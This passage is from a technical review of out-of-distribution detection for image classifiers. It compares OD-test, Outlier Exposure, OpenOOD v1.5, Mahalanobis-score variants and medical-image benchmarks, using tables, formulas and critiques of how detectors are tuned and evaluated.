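4. Repeat step 3 for every other outlier dataset, then return to step 2 with a new fitting dataset. Average all the accuracies.

The size of the family in step 1 depends on the method. MSP leaves only a threshold to set in step 2, while a binary classifier trained directly on ID images and outliers leaves every network weight to set, so nearly all of its learning happens in that step.

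Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs in ten classes. Images range from 784 pixel values in MNIST to 27,648 in STL-10. The datasets served as outliers for one another, and notMNIST and two kinds of random noise were added as further outlier sets. This gave 308 compatible triples, each with a source dataset, one outlier set for fitting and another for testing, compared with 46 pairs for the usual two-dataset test. These counts match six sources and nine outlier sets if two of the datasets are never paired with each other, presumably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nearly all their classes.

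Shafaei and colleagues trained two standard network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, for the methods that need a classifier. They ran more than 10,000 tests across all variants of the methods. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector, although the paper cites it as related work.

### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

Every test has as many outliers as ID images, so guessing scores 50% on every triple, and results from different datasets can be averaged. But as with other balanced benchmarks, the results don't reflect how rare outliers are in practice.

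Accuracy also merges two kinds of error. A detector that accepts every ID image but misses half the outliers scores 75%, the same as one that catches every outlier but rejects half the ID images. The second detector would make the classifier close to useless.

Fixing the threshold in advance exposes a failure that does not show up in AUROC. Suppose ID images score between 0.1 and 0.3 and the fitting outliers score between 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups perfectly. If the test outliers score between 0.4 and 0.5, they all score higher than every ID image, so the AUROC is 100%. But they also fall below the threshold, so the detector accepts them all, and its accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

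A deployed detector could fail in this way. Accuracy is less helpful for finding the cause, since low accuracy can come from a badly placed threshold or from scores that put the images in the wrong order. Setting the threshold on ID data alone is a simple remedy for the first problem, but wrongly ordered scores have no simple remedy. A 2026 study that holds out whole datasets measures the same effect in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

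### Results on the third dataset

The direct binary classifier did better than the other methods on the two datasets it was trained on, reaching near-perfect accuracy, typically after a few passes through the data. It also lost the most accuracy on a third dataset, where it averaged 68% with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. If it still accepted nearly all ID images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

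This can happen because the classifier only has to find some difference between its two datasets. It can tell CIFAR-10 from MNIST by checking for colour, but that rule would also accept photographs of house numbers.

Shafaei and colleagues found that accuracy was generally most overstated for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the outliers used to fit them. The Mahalanobis detector has one weight per layer and a pixel change to tune, which gives it more freedom than MSP but far less than a whole network. The pattern suggests that the detector would lose some accuracy on a third dataset, but it doesn't show how much.

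ODIN was the best method on the larger images, though its average accuracy stayed below 80%. On small images, much simpler methods did about as well. One that compares an image's pixels with those of the nearest training images beat MSP on average over all triples, but its accuracy quickly fell close to chance on larger images. Greater variety among the images also made detection harder. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but is more varied, and detection on it was about as hard as on the larger images.

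MSP and ODIN both detected outliers better on average with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 generally classified images more accurately.

Detectors may be able to do better than these averages. In about a quarter of the triples, the outliers used to fit the detector were random noise, and in others they were digits or clothing while the source dataset was colour photographs. Someone free to choose the outliers would not choose these. Shafaei and colleagues advise using the widest variety of outliers available, but they fitted the detector on one narrow outlier dataset in each test, so their results don't show how much a broader one would help.

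### Training on a broad set of outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* answers that question with a method that trains the classifier itself to be unsure about a large, varied set of outliers. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$ and $K$ classes in total, Outlier Exposure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\,\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

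The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second is smallest when an outlier $x'$ gets the same probability for every class. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for images. After training, the score is still MSP. Outlier Exposure changes the classifier's weights, so it is not a post-hoc method, but on CIFAR-10 the classification error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

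For the CIFAR classifiers, the fitting outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. $\lambda$ was chosen on a separate set of outliers, made of noise and distorted ID images, so the test outliers were not used for training or tuning. The table gives each classifier's average AUROC over eight sets of test outliers.

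| ID dataset | MSP | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The variety of the outliers used for fitting seems to matter more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. More classes also meant more images, so this comparison alone doesn't separate the two effects. But 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as a much larger sample, while the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

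### Why a binary classifier can compete

A broad outlier set also improves the binary classifier that did so badly in OD-test. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained one to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million varied photographs shrunk to CIFAR's resolution, and tested it on seven other outlier sets. Its FPR95, with the threshold set on ID data, averaged 23.5%, compared with 53.0% for MSP on an ordinary classifier and 15.2% for Outlier Exposure trained with the same outliers.

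Bitterwolf and colleagues explain the similarity by working out what each method would learn with unlimited data. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ comes from the ID dataset rather than from the fitting outliers. An ideal binary classifier outputs exactly this number. Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ if $x$ is an ID image. Outlier Exposure then has two targets for $x$: the class probabilities $q_k$, which apply with probability $r$, and an even spread, which applies with probability $1-r$. The output that minimises the expected loss is their weighted average:

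$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,q_k(x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

The MSP score is the largest of these probabilities:

$$\max_k p_k(x) = r(x)\Big[\max_k q_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

Outlier Exposure therefore contains a binary classifier, $r$, and multiplies its output by a measure of the ordinary classifier's confidence, so a low value of either is enough to make an image suspicious. With ten classes, an image with $r = 0.9$ and a top class probability of 95% scores 0.865. The score falls to 0.185 if $r$ drops to 0.1, and to 0.19 if $r$ stays at 0.9 but the top class probability drops to 20%.

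Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network both to separate in-distribution inputs from outliers and to classify inputs, with one output for the first task and the usual class outputs for the second. The binary output alone had an average FPR95 of 19.6%. Multiplying it by the top class probability lowered this to 16.0%, close to Outlier Exposure's result. This suggests that Outlier Exposure improves on a binary classifier by also using class information.

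They also repeated the training with only SVHN as outliers, which is close to an OD-test experiment. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. "Binary" is the binary output of the shared network, and "OE" is Outlier Exposure.

| Test outliers | Binary, fitted on SVHN | OE, fitted on SVHN | Binary, fitted on OpenImages | OE, fitted on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN classrooms | 37.3% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
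| Uniform noise | 38.6% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 65.1% | 83.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 65.7% | 89.6% | 80.8% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2% | 88.3% | 68.3% | 90.0% |

After fitting on SVHN, the binary output separated new SVHN images from CIFAR-10 perfectly but did worse than chance on images of classrooms and noise. Outlier Exposure did much better on those because it also uses the classifier's confidence. Training on SVHN added little, since MSP on an ordinary classifier already averaged about 85%.

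With OpenImages, the binary output became nearly perfect on three of the five sets in the table. It remained poor on CIFAR-100, whose pictures closely resemble those of CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure was hardly better there than an ordinary classifier, which reached 89.6%.

Training on even a large outlier set can fail if the outliers were shrunk with a different resizing method than the ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the network then learns to detect the resizing, so it separates the training data perfectly but learns nothing useful about other outliers.

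Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran the test that OD-test lacks. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector's pixel change and layer weights on OpenImages and tested it on the other datasets. Its average FPR95 was 36.7% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 53.9% with CIFAR-100, against 53.0% and 67.6% for MSP. The gain is real but not clear-cut, because on CIFAR-10 the detector's average AUROC was no higher than MSP's (91.6% against 91.9%). The comparison is also loose, since the Mahalanobis detector ran on the networks that Lee and colleagues released.

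### Hidden overlap between outlier sets

Even a test with separate datasets may be less strict than it appears. The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were taken from 80 Million Tiny Images. When the training outliers also come from that collection, removing the CIFAR images keeps the test images out of training, but the remaining outliers still come from the same source as the test images.

This could matter a great deal when the test outliers come from CIFAR-100. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 was 26.1% after training with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and 54.1% with outliers from OpenImages. The training recipes differed somewhat, so the outlier set may not account for the whole gap, but Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the better results with 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR's origin in that collection. They used OpenImages for their main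 experiments because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive content.

### Outlier Exposure at larger scale

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tests whether the advantage persists with larger images and harder outliers. On CIFAR-10, with 300,000 random web images as fitting outliers, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of MSP from 93.4% to 98.6%. The larger test used ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet, bird species, car models and aircraft types. The test outliers were split into an easy and a hard group, and were new classes of the same kind, such as unfamiliar bird species for the bird classifier. The fitting outliers came from either Places, a set of scene photographs, or YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr. The score was the largest logit.

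| Training (AUROC, easy / hard) | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 94.0% / 82.2% | 90.7% / 82.6% |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 88.4% / 79.2% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% | 84.0% / 71.3% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

With Places, Outlier Exposure helped a little on ImageNet and hurt on the other three. With YFCC15M, which is larger and more varied than Places, it did worse than ordinary training in all eight tests, so a broad outlier set is evidently not enough by itself.

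The paper's explanation is that the fitting outliers have to lie close to the test outliers. It measures this closeness as the average distance in feature space from each test outlier to the nearest fitting outliers. The larger this distance, the worse Outlier Exposure did. A correlation across a handful of datasets can't rule out other causes. For instance, YFCC15M may contain many photographs of the known classes, and training would then lower the classifier's confidence on images it should accept. But 80 Million Tiny Images surely has the same defect, and Outlier Exposure worked well with it.

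Changing the fitting outliers while keeping the test the same gives stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 300,000 web images with YFCC15M lowered the AUROC on iSUN scenes from 98.6% to 94.5%, close to the 94.3% achieved by ordinary training. The same change raised the AUROC on Places365 from 97.3% to 99.6%. So the choice of fitting outliers affects both how much Outlier Exposure helps and which outliers it helps detect.

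*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the outliers used for fitting need not resemble the test outliers. In its example, training a house-number classifier on natural pictures raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. The two findings can both hold if the benefit depends on how far the test outliers are from the ID data. Emojis and natural pictures both look very different from house numbers, so a network that learns to reject one may well reject the other. An unfamiliar bird, however, looks much like the familiar ones, and photographs of scenery teach a network little about the difference. Similarly, in the original Outlier Exposure results, the Places365 classifier's AUROC on 69 new scene categories rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%, although the average over all its test outliers rose by 24 points.

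Outlier Exposure can work on large images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on nine broad groups of ImageNet animals and used the remaining ImageNet classes as training outliers. Compared with ordinary training, Outlier Exposure cut the FPR95 from 73.2% to less than 0.1% on photographs of cars, and from 60.1% to 21.1% on photographs of flowers. The outlier classes included several kinds of car but very few flowers.

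## OpenOOD: a common benchmark with separate tuning data

OD-test gave researchers a strict test procedure, but they kept choosing their own datasets. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the tests in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistency in which datasets served as ID data and which as outliers. Some papers still tuned their detectors on the test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, standardizes the datasets, splits and code, and compares about 40 methods on them. It has four standard benchmarks, named after their ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

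### The CIFAR-10 benchmark

| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
| Tuning the detector, ID side | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Tuning the detector, outlier side | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes |
| Test, ID side | The other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Test, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet without the 20 tuning classes |
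| Test, far-OOD | MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 |

Zhang and colleagues train three 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each detector, they try a range of settings, keep the ones with the highest AUROC on the tuning images, and run the detector on the test images. A group's score is the unweighted average of the AUROCs on its datasets.

They also leave out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with the ID data. The Tiny ImageNet overlap is 12% of the 10,000 images that dataset supplies. If those images stayed in the test and looked just like CIFAR-10 images, a perfect detector would separate the other 88% completely and score 50% on the overlapping ones, for an AUROC of 94%. A higher score would mean that the detector was rejecting images it should accept. Several outlier datasets for ImageNet also contain images that overlap with the ID data.

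### Separate classes from the same source

Although the tuning outliers and the test outliers never share a class, they can share a source. The 20 tuning classes and the Tiny ImageNet test images come from one collection, with pictures framed and shrunk in the same way. A flexible enough detector could learn that common look from the tuning classes and use it to recognise the test classes. By the strict standard of the three-dataset test, Tiny ImageNet therefore doesn't count as an unseen dataset, while the other five outlier datasets do. On ImageNet the overlap is in the far group, because the tuning outliers are 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O and the rest of that dataset is used for testing.

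MSP can't gain from this because it has nothing to tune. The benchmark's results suggest, however, that methods that train on outliers have an advantage. Zhang and colleagues built a training set for these methods from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither CIFAR nor Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Outlier Exposure trained on these images reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the near group, compared with 81.1% for the best post-hoc detector. On the far group it reached 81.4%, and several detectors trained without outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, which is also drawn from ImageNet.

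Separating the classes was still a clear improvement on the first version of the benchmark. *OpenOOD* used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as training outliers, so the training and test outliers shared classes. This should have made the test too easy, but the set also contained pictures of CIFAR classes, and Outlier Exposure trained the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on them. The method's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 near group was only 76.4%, and classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%. With the cleaned outliers of v1.5, the figures are 94.8% and 76.8%.

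### Near and far groups on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier datasets for CIFAR by content. For ImageNet, which is more varied, they grouped them by how well existing detectors did on each one. They labeled the harder datasets (SSB-hard and NINCO) near-OOD and the easier ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) far-OOD.

This makes some conclusions circular. The result that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection is an empirical finding on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it follows from how the groups were made. Zhang and colleagues observe that progress on ImageNet has been slower for near-OOD than for far-OOD data, and suggest that earlier researchers designed their methods with far-OOD data in mind. Another possible reason is that a dataset on which existing methods had made little progress would have been placed in the near group anyway.

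The near-OOD and far-OOD groups also changed between versions. *OpenOOD* originally counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, and Textures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers) as far-OOD. The Mahalanobis score's far-OOD result on ImageNet was 94.0% in the first version and 74.3% in v1.5, but this shouldn't be read as a decline because v1.5 removed MNIST and SVHN from the far group.

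The same problem affects later work, including *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a classifier's loss curves as its weights change. On ImageNet-1K, their measure of the sharpest curvature rises from 702 for ID images to 1,171 for near-OOD and 1,972 for far-OOD images, which they interpret as an effect of growing distribution shift. Since the ImageNet groups are based on detection difficulty, this may only mean that curvature is higher on datasets that are already easy to detect. Their CIFAR-10 result, where the measure rises from 203 to 1,228 and 3,417, is better evidence because the grouping there doesn't depend on any detector.

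### Three versions of the Mahalanobis score

OpenOOD v1.5 includes the Mahalanobis score on penultimate features, the ensemble that adds earlier layers, and a relative variant that corrects the score for how unusual an image is among all training images, regardless of class. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
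| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 60.4% / 73.9% | 46.3% / 66.0% | 49.7% / 67.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 77.0% / 86.4% |

The plain score and the ensemble do worse than MSP in every column, and the ensemble is at or below chance on two of the three near groups. The relative variant beats MSP everywhere except on the CIFAR-100 near group, where the two are level. The plain score also varies widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs on the CIFAR-10 near group, about ten times that of MSP. *OpenOOD*, which ran each method once, had reported 66.5% for the plain score on that group.

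The ensemble's figures are startling next to those of 2018, when Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 98.4% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. It's tempting to read the gap as the price of honest tuning. But the two studies differ in much more than that:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers for fitting | From the test outliers' own dataset | From 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
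| Test outliers for CIFAR-10 | SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| Tiny ImageNet pictures | ODIN's shrunken version, which v1.5 excludes because of visible artifacts | Another version, minus overlapping images |
| Classifier | DenseNet and 34-layer ResNet | 18-layer ResNet, separately trained |
| Pixel change | Chosen from 11 sizes | Not part of the published description |
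| Reported figure | One per pair of datasets | Average over a group and three training runs |

Comparisons within each study remove some of these differences. In Lee and colleagues' study, adding the earlier layers raised the AUROC on SVHN by 4.5 points. In OpenOOD v1.5, the layer ensemble scored 16 points lower than the penultimate features alone on the CIFAR-10 far group. Earlier layers helped when the detector had examples of the outliers it was tested on, and hurt when it had examples of other outliers. This fits the earlier experiments in which a detector fitted on one outlier dataset was tested on another.

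However, different fitting outliers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Bitterwolf and colleagues fitted the same kind of detector on OpenImages, it averaged 91.6% on other outlier sets for CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the ensemble scored below chance on the near group, even though its tuning images came from Tiny ImageNet, one of the two datasets in that group. A detector that had learned even the look of Tiny ImageNet should have done well on that half. The implementation may therefore have contributed to the gap, so the difference between 99% and 74% is not an estimate of how much tuning on the test dataset inflated the 2018 results.

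### No detector leads everywhere

KNN, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, is the best post-hoc detector in OpenOOD v1.5 on the CIFAR-10 near group. It scores 90.6% there but only 71.1% on the ImageNet-1K near group, five points below MSP. ASH, which deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, leads on ImageNet-1K with 78.2% on the near group and 95.7% on the far group, but it falls more than 12 points short of MSP on both CIFAR-10 groups. ASH also loses much of its accuracy on vision transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis score works much better on them than on ResNets.

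Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had reached a similar conclusion with three methods. They trained 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and formed 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. They did not allow tuning on outliers, so they used the Mahalanobis score without its earlier layers and the pixel change.

| Comparison | Pairs won, full ID training set | Pairs won, 10% of the training set |
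|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| ODIN over MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

With the full training set, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP fairly consistently, on 14 of 16 pairs. It lost only with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, on the two outlier datasets that most resemble it, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The second column is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because the ranking changes there even though the outlier datasets stay the same. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

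They then tuned both methods on the test outliers, adjusting only the size of the pixel change for the Mahalanobis score. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, AUROC rose from 81.2% to 96.2% for ODIN and from 88.1% to 94.3% for the Mahalanobis score, which put ODIN ahead. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, neither method improved.

Two toy datasets in the plane show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. In the first, two ID classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier's boundary runs between the clusters. The outliers are on the same side as the second class but farther from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The distance to the nearest training point separates the outliers from the ID points perfectly.

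In the second dataset, most ID points are spread thinly around two distant rings. The outliers lie between the rings, near the decision boundary, and a few members of one class sit close to them. MSP now scores 100%, because its confidence is lowest near the boundary. The distance method scores only 32.5%, because many outliers have a closer neighbour in the training set than ordinary ID points do.

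Combining methods has raised scores. Zhang and colleagues report their highest near-OOD result for ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, for ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each training image. FOLD, from Park and colleagues, is a leading post-hoc method in 2026 among those that follow the OpenOOD protocol. On average, it beats earlier methods by 1.63 points of AUROC and lowers FPR95 by 2.30 points, with about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

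FOLD's score is a cheap measure of curvature. It starts from the function $\log \sum_k \exp z_k$ of the logits $z_k$ and takes its second derivatives with respect to the penultimate features. Since the last layer is linear, the sum of the unmixed second derivatives works out as

$$\sum_k p_k \lVert w_k\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $w_k$ its weights in the last layer. With two classes this is $p_1 p_2 \lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2$. It is near zero when the classifier is sure and largest when it hesitates between classes with very different weights, so the score is related to MSP but also depends on which classes compete. FOLD partly normalises the features before computing the score, to a degree set by an exponent. An automatic version chooses the exponent with stand-in outliers, made by masking logits of ID images. It needs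 no outlier dataset for tuning, and so avoids the shared-source problem altogether.

An average lead of 1.63 points is small compared with the differences between benchmarks. ASH is 2 points ahead of MSP on the ImageNet-1K near group but 13 points behind on the CIFAR-10 near group, so the average is little help in choosing a detector for a new ID dataset.

### Accepting altered images of known classes

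In full-spectrum detection, the detector must accept both ordinary and altered images of known classes and still reject images of new classes. The outliers stay the same, but the ID test set for ImageNet-1K also includes artistic renditions of the classes, a newly collected set of ImageNet-like photographs, and photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

Most detectors lose more than 10 points of AUROC on the near group. MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups, has the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Much of what the detectors pick up in the standard test therefore seems to be a change in how images look. Training on distorted images helps here too. AugMix raises the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares features with a stored template for each class,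 from 61.2% to 69.7%.

Zhang and colleagues regard the drop as a failure, since a detector that rejects altered images discards some that the classifier could have labelled correctly. But the classifier often mislabels altered images, and its accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54.4% on the enlarged ID set. Rejecting a sketch that the classifier would have mislabelled is arguably right, yet the full-spectrum score counts it as an error.

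*OpenMIBOOD* argues for keeping the two abilities separate. In medicine, training data are often too scarce for a classifier to handle a new scanner reliably, and a warning that the scanner has changed may then be more useful than an attempt at a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore reports separately how well detectors distinguish altered images of known classes from ordinary ones. The disagreement is over whether an alarm should mean "new class", in which case altered images should pass, or "don't trust this prediction", in which case many of them shouldn't.

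### Do the rankings carry over to medical images?

*OpenMIBOOD* runs 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks, using an extended version of the OpenOOD code. The classifiers recognise dividing cells in tissue slides (MIDOG), instruments in gallbladder operations (PhaKIR), and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (OASIS-3). The table compares near-OOD AUROC on these tasks with AUROC on the ImageNet-1K near group. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of the training data.

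| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| KNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 77.0% |
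| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

The ranking of these seven detectors nearly reverses between the ImageNet-1K near group and medical images. The Mahalanobis ensemble goes from the worst post-hoc method to the best, and MSP is barely better than chance on medical images.

MSP fails because the classifiers are often more confident about outliers than about ID images. When the instrument classifier predicts a grasper, its average confidence is 79% on ID images but 94% on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that feature-based methods benefit because medical images vary little and there are few classes, which may make the clusters of features more compact, but it leaves the question open.

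Some of the reversal comes from how the test is built. Many of its near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data in scanner, hospital or species as well as in content. CT scans count as near-OOD for the brain-scan classifier even though they show the same patients with the same diagnoses. A detector that responds to the look of an image does well on such data. The tuning data is also less separate from the test data than in OpenOOD v1.5, because the tuning outliers are held out from the same near-OOD datasets used in the test. That favours the ensemble, whose layer weights depend on those outliers.

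The ensemble scored between 98.5% and 100% on the far-OOD datasets, which supplied no tuning images, so tuning on the test datasets can't be the only reason for its success. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes that success to the early layers, which respond to edges and colours and so to a change of equipment. The ensemble almost perfectly separates ID images from tissue of another species imaged with a different scanner at another institution, but it does much worse on a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution as the ID data.

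## CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: when the datasets are similar

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of 32 × 32 pixel images from 80 Million Tiny Images. No class appears in both, but many are closely related. For instance, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has buses and pickup trucks. House numbers from SVHN differ from CIFAR images in framing and colour as well as content, but a detector separating the two CIFAR datasets has little to use except the classes. OpenOOD therefore treats each dataset as near-OOD for the other.

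### One detector on similar and dissimilar outliers

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) ran one detector on both kinds of outliers. They fine-tuned a large pretrained network on one of the CIFAR datasets and computed the Mahalanobis score from its penultimate-layer features, without fitting anything on outliers. They count outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 in the last column is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

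| ID dataset | Test outliers | AUROC | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 97.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 18.7% |

Replacing SVHN with the other CIFAR dataset lowers AUROC by less than two points, but it more than triples the false alarms for CIFAR-10 and more than doubles them for CIFAR-100. Detection is also harder with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, probably because an unfamiliar picture is more likely to resemble one of a hundred classes than one of ten.

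Some apparent detection errors come from mislabelled images in the datasets. Fort and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 detector scored as most in-distribution. The top two were a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so it was correct to accept both images. The next highest were automobiles and trucks that looked like buses and streetcars.

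One of the researchers also tried the task by hand, picking CIFAR-10 images out of a mixture of the two datasets, and reached an AUROC of 95.9% over 3,780 images. The network's 98.5% is higher, but the comparison favours the network because the researcher gave yes-or-no answers, while the network gave graded scores, which usually produce a higher AUROC.

Similar outliers aren't always harder to detect than dissimilar ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports per-dataset results on OpenOOD v1.5 for ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. MSP's AUROC was 78.5% and 82.1% on the two near datasets, and between 76.1% and 79.2% on the four far ones. Similarity makes little difference here because these classifiers' confidence doesn't separate any of the six datasets well from CIFAR-100.

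### Directions the classifier hardly uses

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi examined which parts of the feature space the Mahalanobis score depends on. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions:

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the features $z$ lie from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along that direction. The directions are ordered from largest variance to smallest. A small deviation counts heavily along directions in which the training features hardly vary.

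A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had 512 penultimate features. A simple classifier trained on only the first nine directions in this feature space classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing, but those 503 directions were enough to detect SVHN images.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also removed the classes from the score. Their marginal Mahalanobis score fits a single Gaussian, with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, to all the training features:

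$$M_0(x) = -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_0\big)^\top \hat\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_0\big)$$

The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using penultimate features without the pixel change.

| Directions used | Nearest class mean | Single mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 10th to 512th | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| First 9 | 88.1% | not reported |

So neither the class means nor the directions that matter most for classification were needed. When the two scores also used the earlier layers and the pixel change, and were fitted as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, they stayed within a point of each other on all 18 dataset pairs.

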